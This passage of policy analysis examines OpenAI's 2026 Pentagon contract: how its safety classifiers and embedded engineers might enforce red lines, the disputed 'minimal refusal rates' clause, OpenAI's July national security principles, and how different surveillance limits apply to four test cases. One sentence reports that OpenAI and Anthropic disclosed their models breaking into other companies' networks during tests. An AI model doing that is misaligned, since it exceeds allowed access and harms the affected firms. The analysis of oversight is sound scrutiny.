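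OpenAI's classifier might also block something that the Pentagon considers lawful. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduced, former Army general counsel Brad Carson gave the example of a search for everyone in Tulsa who had a Samsung phone near a certain street on 2 March. Carson thought a determined Pentagon lawyer could argue that the March amendment allows a single search like this because it is neither "tracking" nor "monitoring", but OpenAI could reasonably disagree.

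Tillipman asked whether the safety stack or the permission for any lawful use would then prevail. The answer is not in the published clauses, none of which mentions the safety stack. OpenAI lists control of the stack as part of the agreement, and according to Goldman, Altman told staff that the company would also decide which models to deploy and where. But OpenAI has not published any contract language that gives it these rights.

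Mowshowitz described a legal theory that would make this gap more serious. Under it, a supplier whose contract permits all lawful uses may have no right to build a system that deliberately blocks some of them, but it can block a use the contract forbids because it is only enforcing what both sides agreed. He did not vouch for the theory. If it is right, the March amendment gave OpenAI firmer grounds for blocking surveillance of Americans, but not for blocking weapons uses.

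The government has been pushing against refusals in general. Tillipman read Hegseth's January memorandum as aimed at technical safeguards as well as contract terms. She also pointed to a draft clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies. The clause would stop AI systems from refusing work because of a supplier's "discretionary policies". Altman told employees that a competitor, probably xAI, would in effect promise the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want."

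OpenAI may have less control than it did in February, because a stricter classifier could arguably count as a modification that needs government approval under the June presidential memorandum.

Reuters reported on 17 March that OpenAI would sell its models to defence agencies through Amazon's cloud business, for classified and unclassified work. Tillipman warned that when a model reaches the military through another company, the rights and restrictions may be split across several contracts. OpenAI has not said whether it, Amazon or the Pentagon keeps the logs.

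### Engineers inside the military

Under the contract amendment of 27 February, which The Intercept obtained, OpenAI engineers work inside the military and help government employees install and use the system. They can go to "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands, which run American military operations. One, Central Command, reportedly used Claude for "target identification" during the bombing of Iran.

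An engineer in such a headquarters could see, among other things a classifier cannot detect, whether officers really examine the targets a model suggests. This is probably OpenAI's best chance of noticing if human control becomes a formality. But the engineers are there to help the command use the system, which makes it awkward for them to report such a problem. They also could not describe a classified operation to colleagues without clearances, who may include the people deciding how OpenAI should respond.

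The Pentagon does not want OpenAI's opinions on military actions but agreed to hear its expertise on how to apply the technology, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*. For example, an engineer could warn that the model confuses two types of vehicle in poor light. It is less clear how the Pentagon would receive a warning that a mission crosses one of OpenAI's red lines, because such a warning is partly technical and partly a judgement about the mission.

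OpenAI's safety researchers are supposed to be "in the loop" and help improve the systems over time. This could mean that they read flagged prompts every day, or only that someone consults them before an update. The Pentagon employs more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilians, so a few researchers could check only a tiny part of what those people do. OpenAI has written that government oversight becomes "nearly impossible" when small teams with old methods must review systems working at machine speed. Its own researchers would have the same difficulty unless software chose what they read.

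Anthropic's experience is not encouraging. Mowshowitz, who relied partly on private sources, understood that Anthropic had engineers who could monitor queries to Claude Gov. That seems to conflict with the court's finding that the company could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. When Bloomberg asked Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether Claude had been involved in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. Anthropic's engineers may have seen nothing, or they may have known something they could not tell him. Either way, he lacked the information he would need to decide whether to withdraw.

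### Ending the agreement

OpenAI wrote that, "As with any contract", it could terminate if the Pentagon violated the terms. But Tillipman explained that under ordinary procurement rules, a contractor in a dispute must usually keep working and seek money afterwards.

OpenAI's agreement probably falls outside those rules, because it amends a 2025 prototype deal that HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists as an "other transaction agreement". The parties to such an agreement negotiate their own procedures for disputes and termination, so OpenAI may have secured a right to leave quickly or may have almost no right to leave.

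A contractual right might not be enough to enforce the limits. Tillipman cited a Washington Post report that the administration would use "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic told the military to stop using it before a replacement was ready. OpenAI is less likely to face this because the Pentagon has other suppliers. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, reported that on 1 May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies for its classified networks. Having these alternatives also makes a threat by OpenAI to leave less effective.

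According to HigherGov, the prototype agreement runs until June 2027. OpenAI could decline to extend it without proving a violation, which may be a more realistic way out than termination. Declining to extend it would not address a breach before then.

### The papers The Intercept obtained

The Intercept published its findings on 8 September 2026. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which helped with the freedom-of-information lawsuit, has posted the papers online, and The Intercept links to them. The government blacked out much of the 400-odd pages, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

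The readable parts of the contracts show closer cooperation than the companies had described. Under all four contracts, the companies could receive test data and briefings on military missions and threats. In return, they would advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and brief it on how they expected their models to develop. The mission briefings might give OpenAI some idea of how the military uses its models. But the briefings' stated purpose is to guide the development of the technology, and a company could not rely on them to discover misuse.

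The contracts also call for the companies to forecast the dangers of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said this was a conflict of interest and wanted independent assessors to do it instead. She also questioned whether the companies were fit to design guardrails, since OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' networks during tests.

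Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, thought the papers cast doubt on the companies' red lines, partly because all four contracts mention refining models for "autonomous systems". That phrase is weak evidence because it covers unarmed drones and ordinary software as well as weapons.

The amendment of 27 February is the most useful document for judging enforcement, because it is the only released contract for a classified deployment. The government blacked out its entire "System Oversight" section. The title would fit a section that lets OpenAI inspect logs, requires the Pentagon to supervise its own users, or even gives the Pentagon a say over changes to OpenAI's safeguards.

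None of the released Google or xAI papers has an oversight section. This is weak evidence that OpenAI negotiated better terms, because those papers predate the companies' classified-network agreements, which the government had not yet produced. Google's agreement was among those of 1 May. OpenAI was also part of that group, so its terms may have changed again since February. The Intercept does not mention finding a signed copy of the March amendment.

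### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The argument about refusals concerns P00003, an updated version of OpenAI's prototype contract. In the copy that the government released, OpenAI was to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". The contract defined Mission Models as models for national security work that "have minimal refusal rates". On 6 February, both sides signed a separate document recording OpenAI's agreement to an expanded version P00003.

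The Intercept had asked the Pentagon for final, executed contracts and told it to leave out drafts. None of the papers it received is marked as a draft. When The Intercept asked whether the clause was in the final agreement, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed and executed version.

Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, then said the document might be a draft but that he was not sure what it was. He promised a full account of how the Pentagon had come to release it, and later stopped replying.

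OpenAI's denial was much firmer. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the company "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'". He described the document as an apparent earlier draft from the Pentagon and said OpenAI had rejected the wording and the Pentagon had removed it. Days later, the government's lawyer also said the document was not the final version and promised to provide the "correct document", but gave no date. There is no public sign that the Pentagon had released it by early December.

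Both sides' statements leave little doubt that the Pentagon wanted the wording, since Evans himself attributed it to the Pentagon. The parties clearly signed some version of P00003 on 6 February, but they dispute whether it contained the clause. The signature is on a separate document, so it cannot show whether the clause was included.

OpenAI's account is probably right, because a flat denial would be reckless if the Pentagon might soon have to release an executed contract that disproved it. The lawyer's first answer is still hard to dismiss, because the question was meant to confirm which version was final. The Pentagon's denial was also narrower than OpenAI's. Its spokesman, Jacob Bliss, said that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract" with the company. That could be true even if the parties had signed the clause on 6 February and replaced it on 27 February.

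The Intercept sued OpenAI in 2024 for using its articles to train ChatGPT, and the case is continuing. The publication disclosed the lawsuit in its reporting and included OpenAI's denial. The strongest evidence against OpenAI's account came from the government's lawyer.

### What a model that rarely refuses could still refuse

Khlaaf thought that "minimal refusal" probably meant "little or no safeguards". It could have meant that, but it could also describe a model that still refuses requests that cross the red lines. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined to help The Intercept prioritise targets for drone strikes, and a military customer would regard many refusals of this kind as faults. A refusal rate also counts harmless requests. If one request in 10,000 crosses a red line, a model that refuses only those requests has a refusal rate of 0.01%.

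The released definition includes no exception for the red lines. An engineer who had to meet it could lower the rate by making the model more accurate about which requests to refuse, or by simply making it more compliant. OpenAI has said it won't supply "guardrails off" models or remove "key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security work, but it has not said which safeguards are key.

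The Pentagon had some reason to expect agreement. Albergotti reported that Google and xAI had already removed some restrictions from their models. But OpenAI kept its standard guardrails on GenAI.mil that same month, which fits Evans's account.

### Whether OpenAI had defined its guardrails

The papers give less support than expected to Kalinowski's complaint that the guardrails were undefined. By 27 February the contract had a section on oversight and a provision for engineers, so OpenAI had put more in writing than the clauses it published. Evans's account also implies that OpenAI was bargaining over refusals by 6 February, almost three weeks before Altman and Michael began talks on classified use, and so had not developed its position on safeguards in just three days.

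But if the signed version of 6 February contains the clause, OpenAI had agreed to minimise refusals three weeks before it presented its safety stack as a main protection against misuse. That would be worse than failing to define the guardrails.

The "correct document" could settle what OpenAI signed on 6 February but might not show what OpenAI owes the Pentagon now. The heading about testing and refining Mission Models reappears in the 27 February amendment, and this time the government blacked out everything beneath it. OpenAI's classified contract therefore still provides for such models, but the public cannot read how it defines them.

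## OpenAI's national security principles of July 2026

On 8 July 2026, four months after Kalinowski resigned, OpenAI published five pages of principles on how governments may use its models for national security and law enforcement. The principles came too late to shape the contract she objected to, but they are the closest OpenAI has come to publishing the deliberation she found missing. They are therefore a fair test of whether the company now handles these questions more carefully.

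### How OpenAI wrote them

OpenAI introduced the principles in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), which describes a "cross-company effort". The company held listening sessions and involved employees from research, safety, policy and government partnerships. It also brought in David Kris to help run the process and give "his independent judgment". Kris led the Justice Department's National Security Division from 2009 to 2011 and co-wrote a leading treatise on surveillance law, so he was well placed to spot the kind of gap that outsiders had found in the February contract.

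Employees had far more opportunity to contribute than in the few hours between the all-hands meeting and Altman's announcement on 27 February. Their influence is harder to judge because OpenAI has not said when the sessions began, what employees asked for or whether the draft changed as a result. It did not publish Kris's advice with the principles, so outsiders can't tell whether he wanted stricter limits.

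OpenAI said it was publishing the principles as it expanded its government work on cyber defence and biosecurity. The month before, it had set up cyber partnerships with Australia, Japan, Germany and several other governments. ChatGPT was also due on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's in-house platform, in early July (Kelley and Konkel, 2026, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*). It makes sense for a company to settle its rules before taking on more of this work. In February, OpenAI had more or less taken on the work first and settled the rules afterwards.

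### What the principles set up

The four principles are broad:

1. OpenAI supports government uses of AI that benefit people.
2. It gives priority to partners that share its values.
3. It has an obligation to ensure that AI strengthens democratic institutions and does not concentrate power.
4. In national security and law enforcement, AI should support human judgement and keep humans accountable.

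Most governments could endorse all four, so the list of uses that OpenAI will not support matters more. Those uses are mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions (including uses of force) without appropriate human judgement and accountability, and attempts to evade the law or oversight. The definition of surveillance covers anyone within a government's jurisdiction. The passage on force does not require a human decision on every action. OpenAI can still support intelligence work and offensive military operations.

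To apply the principles, OpenAI promised "a set process" for reviewing national security and law enforcement "opportunities". Suppose a police force wants a model to rank suspects for arrest. The principles rule out letting the model decide that somebody meets the legal standard for arrest. Reviewers might still approve the tool if an officer examines the evidence each time. They would record their reasons and start from that record if a border agency later asked for something similar. OpenAI compares this to the common law, where judges' decisions build up into rules, and expects to accumulate its own "case law".

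OpenAI may "narrow, suspend, or end" a partnership after "sustained or systemic misalignment" with a partner. This threshold could be high, since one serious misuse might be neither sustained nor systemic. The option to narrow a partnership is still useful, because the only contractual remedy OpenAI had named in February was termination, which would be a drastic response to an analyst profiling a single protester.

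### Who decides

OpenAI has not named the people who run the process or said whether they can stop a deal. It calls their conclusions "recommendations", which suggests that someone else, presumably a senior executive, makes the final decision.

Several recent recruits might have a part in it. Sarah Yager became OpenAI's first human rights and responsible deployment lead in June. Despite its headline, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the job of Zier, a former deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense, only as leading "national security strategic initiatives". In November OpenAI appointed Dan Driscoll, a former Army secretary, partly to help its teams understand what national security institutions need. Nobody has publicly described any of the three as having a veto.

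The principles don't set a minimum time for a review or require OpenAI to finish one before it signs, which is the most important omission for anyone who shares Kalinowski's worry about haste. OpenAI could review another urgent Pentagon offer and announce a deal within two days of receiving it without breaking any rule in the document. The principles also give no role to the board or its Safety and Security Committee.

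OpenAI promised to share its precedents "with the company", subject to legal and security obligations, but did not promise to publish them. The comparison with common law is generous, since courts normally hear both sides, publish their reasons and allow appeals. OpenAI's reviewers might hear mainly from colleagues who want the contract, and employees without clearances might never see the most important decisions. Some secrecy is unavoidable, but even the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court publishes some of its opinions in redacted form. OpenAI could at least report how many proposals it reviews and how many it rejects.

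### Whether the principles bind the existing contract

OpenAI wrote that the principles "apply to" its existing work with the Pentagon and that the contract's restrictions are "consistent with" them. But OpenAI wrote the principles by itself, so they do not bind the Pentagon unless the Pentagon agrees to them, and OpenAI has not announced a contract amendment that adds them.

The second statement can be true even if the contract permits things that the principles rule out. In the earlier example, a Pentagon office has a model score people's loyalty and acts on the scores automatically. The published clause forbids this only where a law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires a person to approve the decision. The principles have no such condition and rule out systems that automatically trigger decisions with direct consequences for someone's rights, liberty or legal status. The office could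 therefore comply with the contract while doing something that OpenAI says it does not support.

OpenAI would then have to rely on persuasion or its own software. A renewal of the agreement in June 2027 or any request to serve the NSA would be an obvious occasion to use the new process.

OpenAI also seems to expect to see less of the Pentagon's activity than it suggested in February. It wrote then that it could "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines. In July it accepted that its "visibility may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings. It wanted government officials to oversee high-risk deployments, with audit logs and misuse classifiers added "where the risk warrants". The two positions are compatible, because checking a contract is a narrower job than overseeing a government. But OpenAI's July principles leave more of the oversight to officials, who may have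 less freedom than OpenAI to object.

### Help for government overseers

On 18 August, OpenAI announced an initiative to help those officials. Over a year, OpenAI will provide democratic oversight bodies with $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products. It will also work with them on pilot tools for examining decisions that officials made with AI.

An inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog) might use such a tool to reconstruct how an office came to investigate someone. The tool would show in one place the records the model received, its answers and any other software it used, so the inspector could check whether officials there had followed the evidence or accepted the model's bad answer. OpenAI wants the tools to work with other companies' models where feasible, which matters because the Pentagon uses several suppliers.

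This is a sensible response to a real problem, but $5 million is a small sum to divide among the oversight bodies of several democracies, and some of it will be credits they can spend only with OpenAI. OpenAI named no recipients in the announcement.

The initiative will also do little to help OpenAI enforce its own contract. The participating institutions will control the evidence and findings, which only authorised government officials may see. That protects the inspectors' independence, and OpenAI was right to accept it, but an inspector could discover a breach of OpenAI's red lines without OpenAI or the public learning of it.

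### The bills before Congress

OpenAI wrote in July that it supports "legislative efforts" on some of the riskiest military uses of AI, including domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. It did not name a bill, although its public policy agenda had named the state AI safety laws it supported a month earlier (OpenAI, 2026). On 26 November, Broadband Breakfast still listed which military uses OpenAI wanted Congress to regulate as a question to watch.

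These bills cover the subjects OpenAI mentioned:

- The AI Guardrails Act, which Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced on 17 March, would ban the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorization and from using AI to spy on Americans, according to *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026), from the senator's office.
- The Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act, from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would prevent mass domestic surveillance with AI and require that operators can monitor and switch off autonomous systems. *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026), from Coons's office, adds that it would direct the Pentagon to maximise its use of AI.
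- The Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act would give a designated commander "ultimate discretion" over force and restrict some purchases of personal data. *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, says it would also protect staff who report misuse, the people on whom enforcement may depend.
- The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, a House bill with sponsors from both parties, would require human judgement in decisions to use lethal force. *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from Representative Sara Jacobs's office, dates it to 17 July, nine days after OpenAI's principles.

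Slotkin's bill appeared ten days after Kalinowski resigned and comes closest to her wording, but its proposed ban on spying on Americans lacks her exception for judicial oversight. None of the four announcements mentions an endorsement from OpenAI. The House sponsors listed supporters, including Win Without War and the veterans' group Common Defense.

The Coons-Reed bill has advanced furthest. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put much of it into its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defence policy. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) noted that the draft would turn the Pentagon's existing standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, while largely endorsing lethal autonomous weapons. The association found the draft's protections against domestic surveillance less specific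 than those in rival Democratic bills. The draft would still ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026).

This draft is probably the easiest of the proposals for OpenAI to support, because its standard for force is close to the one in the principles. A law would also make the standard harder for the Pentagon to change, which neither the principles nor the published contract does. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that on 5 June President Trump ordered an update to the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive within 90 days. The committee sent its bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to nine.

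Progress since then has been slow. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that there was no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. On 8 October, Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reported a more modest proposal for new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. Two weeks later, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to put strong limits in the defence bill.

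*Defense, 2027*, a summary of the separate military spending bill by Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, gives the defence bill's number as S. 4784. There is no public sign that Congress had enacted it or any of the four separate bills by early December. Congress usually passes a defence authorization act around the end of the year, so the AI provisions could still become law, but the House and Senate may change or drop them first.

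### Repair or justification

Neither Kalinowski nor any other former OpenAI employee appears to have commented publicly on the principles, and civil-society groups seem to have paid them little attention. In March, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argued that the government interprets "applicable law" loosely enough to justify mass surveillance and then fights to keep courts from examining it. That objection still applies to OpenAI's principles, which leave hard trade-offs over force and privacy to governments that are accountable and follow the rule of law. This is reasonable if outsiders can check whether a government meets those conditions, but EFF argues that they often can't.

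The best evidence that OpenAI has improved its process comes from Yager's work. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's Human Rights Lead*, reported that OpenAI approached Yager shortly after signing the Pentagon contract. Yager hesitated, suspecting the company might want a figurehead, but took the job after talking to younger employees who were "very worried about what they are creating". Since then, outside experts have tried high-stakes prompts on the models, and engineers have adjusted them in response. Yager, who was also concerned with how the models handle the laws of war, said this "had never been done before". The testing is a practical improvement, but its novelty suggests that OpenAI agreed to put its models on classified networks without first running a useful test.

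A sceptic could argue that the listening sessions mostly produced a justification for what OpenAI had already agreed to, since the main ideas were older than the July document. In April, Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI national security lead endorses ‘appropriate human judgment’ in AI* (2026) reported that Sasha Baker, the company's head of national security policy, was already using the Pentagon's phrase. In a statement in a June Amnesty International document, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its policies had "long prohibited" automating high-stakes national security decisions without appropriate human review. On the day it published the principles, the company declared its existing contract consistent with them.

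The sceptic's case is plausible but incomplete, because a company that only wanted to justify the contract would have had little reason to adopt a stricter rule on automated decisions than the contract's. The new process may well improve OpenAI's next deal, though it has done less for the one Kalinowski objected to. OpenAI amended the surveillance terms within days in March, but it announced no change to the weaker clause on automated decisions when it published the principles in July.

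## The limits on surveillance compared

OpenAI had promised since February to prevent "mass domestic surveillance", but it did not publish a definition until the July principles. The principles define it as "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring" by a government of its own population or of other people within its jurisdiction. The definition also covers inferring sensitive traits about identifiable people to disadvantage them, retaliating against people for lawfully exercising their rights, and fabricating evidence.

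Kalinowski objected to surveillance of Americans "without judicial oversight". Anthropic wanted its contract to exclude mass domestic surveillance. OpenAI's February clause ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Its March amendment also ruled out intentional "domestic surveillance" of Americans, including through the use of data the government had bought.

The same request can be acceptable under one of these limits and forbidden under another, even though they sound alike. The limits differ mostly because they relate differently to existing surveillance law, which requires a judge's approval for only some kinds of spying.

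### What the law already allows

The Fourth Amendment generally requires officials to get a warrant before they search something a person can reasonably expect to keep private, such as a home or the contents of a phone. To get one, they must show a judge probable cause, which in a criminal case means good reason to expect evidence of a crime. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court applied this requirement to the long-term location records that phone companies keep. But investigators in that case had compelled a company to hand over its records. The court did not decide whether an agency needs a warrant to buy similar records, and it did not address collection for national security.

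Agencies do buy location records, and the usual defence is that the seller hands them over voluntarily. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, pointed out that the executive branch has never publicly explained how its purchases fit with the 2018 ruling, and that no independent court had reviewed them. Laperruque, who works on surveillance at the Center for Democracy & Technology, cited US Special Operations Command's purchase of bulk location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users.

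The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) covers spying inside the United States for foreign intelligence. Under its ordinary procedure, the government must show the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court probable cause that its target is a foreign power or acts for one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). The court hears only the government's side. Americans can be targets, but a judge has to consider the case against each target individually.

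Section 702 of the same act requires much less court review. It lets agencies collect the calls and emails of foreigners abroad from American communications companies. The court approves the rules for choosing targets and for storing and searching what the agencies collect, and each approval lasts up to a year. The court does not approve the individual targets, of whom there were 349,823 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on the news site anoni.net.

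Section 702 bars agencies from intentionally targeting Americans. They still collect an American's messages whenever that person writes to a target, and they can search the database for them by name or email address without a warrant. The FBI made 7,413 searches for Americans' data in 2025, down from 119,383 in 2022. The FBI is not part of the Pentagon, but the National Security Agency (NSA) is, and it collects the messages and can also search them.

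Section 702 was in force when Kalinowski resigned. In *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, Sledge (2026) explained that it lapsed on 12 June because Congress had not renewed it, but that collection can continue until 17 March 2027 under the court's existing orders. In *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, Baratta (2026) reported a plan to restore the law through the annual defence bill. The government says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. Opponents want Congress to require a warrant for searches aimed at Americans. As of 18 November, negotiators had not settled whether the defence bill would include the renewal.

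If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target once the existing orders expire. This could address Kalinowski's concern more than any clause in OpenAI's contract, because agencies would collect far fewer of the messages they can now search without a warrant. Agencies might try to collect those messages in other ways. Two senior Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, have already suggested that the administration draft an executive order to fill the gap, according to the Congressional Research Service.

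Much spying abroad falls outside FISA, under Executive Order 12333, and no court approves it beforehand. The NSA has used the order for programmes such as Dishfire, which stored text messages, and Laperruque noted that these programmes collected data on millions of people. Agencies can collect Americans' messages this way when Americans write to foreigners, or when an agency collects everything passing through a network. Military and intelligence agencies also rely on the order when they buy commercial data.

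### Four test cases

In each of these cases, someone at the Pentagon uses an AI model to handle information about Americans in the United States:

- Bought location data: A military command buys phone-location records and has the model build movement histories of 10,000 Americans. No court is involved.
- Database search: An analyst searches a Section 702 database for one American's messages without a warrant and asks the model to summarise them.
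- Court-approved watch: The foreign intelligence court has approved surveillance of one American as a suspected foreign agent, and the model sorts the intercepted messages.
- Swept-up data: The model sorts messages that an agency collected from foreign targets. Many are to or from Americans, but nobody has asked about those people.

Each judgment in the table covers one text and is based on the ordinary meaning of its words. In practice, the Pentagon would have to follow both OpenAI's February clause and its March amendment, because OpenAI added the amendment without announcing that it had removed the earlier clause.

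| Text | Bought location data | Database search | Court-approved watch | Swept-up data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalinowski's line | Forbidden, if analysing bought records counts as surveillance, because no court is involved | Unclear, because a court approved the rules for searching but not this search | Allowed, because a court approved it | Unclear under Section 702, where a court approves the programme; probably forbidden under Executive Order 12333, where none does |
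| Anthropic's exception | Forbidden, because this is the use Amodei described | Probably allowed, because it concerns one person | Allowed, because it concerns one person | Probably allowed as foreign intelligence, unless someone uses the data to profile Americans in bulk |
| OpenAI's February clause | Probably allowed, because bought data may not be "private information" | Probably allowed, if the analyst follows the search rules | Allowed, because the order complies with FISA and limits the monitoring | Probably allowed, because the collection has a foreign purpose and some rules |
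| OpenAI's March amendment | Forbidden, because it names bought data and the tracking is deliberate | Unclear, because the search is deliberate but the government may not call it surveillance | Forbidden on its face, though "consistent with applicable laws" may create an exception | Probably allowed, because nobody is aiming at the Americans |
| OpenAI's July definition | Unclear, because approval by Pentagon lawyers may make it "authorized" | Probably allowed, if the search rules authorise and limit it | Allowed, provided a person decides that the target meets the legal standard | Probably allowed, if the programme has authority and limits |

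### How the five limits differ

Kalinowski's line depends on a court and applies to a single person. The database search is the hardest case because she wrote "oversight", which is looser than "warrant". The foreign intelligence court has to find that the search rules comply with the Fourth Amendment, so an official could truthfully say that a judge oversees the searches. But the judge never hears the name of the American whose messages the analyst wants to read. If Kalinowski meant that a court should consider each person, the search crosses her line.

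Anthropic's exception depends on scale. According to Mowshowitz, who relied partly on private sources, Anthropic offered late in its talks with the Pentagon to allow work on data collected under FISA, provided Claude did not have to analyse large amounts of commercial and public data on Americans. So Anthropic would probably have tolerated a search for one American's messages, though Kalinowski might have objected to it.

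Anthropic's exception would rule out a large court-approved programme, such as bulk collection of phone records, that Kalinowski's words do not exclude. Neither limit is therefore stricter in every case. Amodei gave no number at which surveillance becomes "mass", so an agency that made thousands of individual searches a year could argue that it had never carried out mass surveillance.

OpenAI's February clause gives the least protection of the five. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* objected that the laws the clause cites were already in force when the government collected the phone records of millions of Americans. The clause's ban on "unconstrained monitoring" adds little to those laws. Mike Masnick of Techdirt, a technology policy site, argued that the NSA would not describe any of its surveillance as unconstrained, because all of it has rules, even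 if those rules let the agency keep nearly everything.

The March amendment is much stricter. It drops "unconstrained", does not require the surveillance to be "mass", and explicitly covers commercially acquired data. Kalinowski's red line covers such data only if "surveillance" includes analysing it.

The amendment may forbid even court-approved surveillance, which Kalinowski's line plainly allows, because it bars intentional domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and has no express exception for court orders. The Pentagon would presumably answer that court-approved surveillance is "consistent with applicable laws". But if that phrase permits court-approved surveillance because it is legal, it is harder to explain why the phrase doesn't permit other legal surveillance. OpenAI could reply that the amendment singles out purchased data, so the Pentagon gave up using that data for surveillance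 even if it kept the right to carry out court orders. This is a sensible compromise, but the parties did not write it down.

The dispute over court orders is unlikely to come up often, since it is usually the FBI that investigates suspected foreign agents inside the United States. The exclusion of the NSA and similar agencies makes the dispute even less likely. The exclusion matters more for the database search. If it is binding, an NSA analyst cannot use OpenAI's model to summarise the messages, whatever "surveillance" means. Laperruque asked whether the analyst could avoid the exclusion by working in a joint task force or asking another Pentagon office to run the request. OpenAI has not published an answer.

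OpenAI's July definition is broader than the March amendment in several ways. It covers foreigners in the United States, and it includes "analysis", so an agency could not avoid it by arguing that surveillance ends once the data has been collected. Despite the word "mass", it sets no minimum number of people. The ban on retaliation would also protect the protest organiser in the earlier example if the Pentagon wanted to punish them for the protest, even if its lawyers had approved the profile.

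The July definition is probably weaker on bought data, though. Its general ban exempts programmes that are both authorised and constrained, and OpenAI did not require the authorisation to come from a court. The Defense Intelligence Agency's lawyers approved its purchases of Americans' location data, and that approval could count as authorisation. The 10,000 movement histories might then be acceptable under the July definition if the command followed some rules for using them. OpenAI could still refuse, because it interprets its own principles, but the March amendment would give it a clearer reason to do so.

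None of the five limits clearly forbids swept-up data in every form. Laperruque calculated that if only 1% of the prayer app's 98 million users were American, Special Operations Command would have acquired location data on nearly a million Americans, arguably without any "deliberate" tracking. The command is not an intelligence agency, so the exclusion of agencies "like the NSA" would probably not apply to it. An officer there could have the model search the records for foreign militants and process many Americans' movements in doing so. The officer would clearly violate the March amendment only by deliberately tracking the Americans.

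### The qualifying words in the March amendment

Critics of the amendment focused on "intentionally" and "deliberate" because intelligence agencies already distinguish between the people they target and those whose data they collect "incidentally". The Intercept explained that incidental does not mean accidental. An agency can know in advance that it will collect many Americans' messages and still call this incidental, because its targets are the foreigners those Americans write to. EFF made the same objection and called the qualifiers "weasel words".

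Section 702 supports the critics' case. Congress forbade agencies to "intentionally" target Americans under it, but officials can search the resulting database for Americans' messages. In a well-known exchange in March 2013, an official relied on a similar word. Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered no, and then "not wittingly". Documents that Edward Snowden leaked a few months later showed that the NSA did so routinely. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept that the reference to intentional surveillance was "the get out of jail free card".

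There is still a good reason to require intent. Suppose an analyst gives the model a list of numbers from a captured militant's phone, and one of them belongs to an American. Without that requirement, the analyst might break the contract before finding out whose number it was. But the parties could have allowed for honest mistakes and still prohibited anyone from searching for the American once the analyst knew. The published amendment doesn't clearly do this.

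The word "surveillance" may be a more serious problem than "intentionally", because even a deliberate act is allowed if it is not surveillance. Laperruque noted that the government has long applied the word only to collecting information, not to searching for an American in a database it already holds. Brad Carson, the former Army general counsel, made a similar argument in comments that Mowshowitz published. He said FISA's definition concerns acquiring the contents of communications, so a hostile Pentagon lawyer could classify the study of bought records as mere data analysis.

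This argument is a better defence for the analyst who searches a database for one American's emails than for the command that maps 10,000 people's movements from bought location data. The amendment expressly prohibits surveillance through the "procurement or use" of commercially acquired information, and analysing a record is an ordinary way of using it. No similar wording covers messages an agency has intercepted. A movement history is also hard to describe as anything other than tracking.

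The opening phrase, "Consistent with applicable laws", could limit the whole ban to surveillance that is already illegal. However, the ban mentions commercial data, which is legal to buy, and this suggests that it covers more. The amendment's list of laws omits Executive Order 12333, which the February clause cites. The omission might help OpenAI resist a claim that the order permits a purchase, but only a little, because the word "including" allows for laws that aren't listed.

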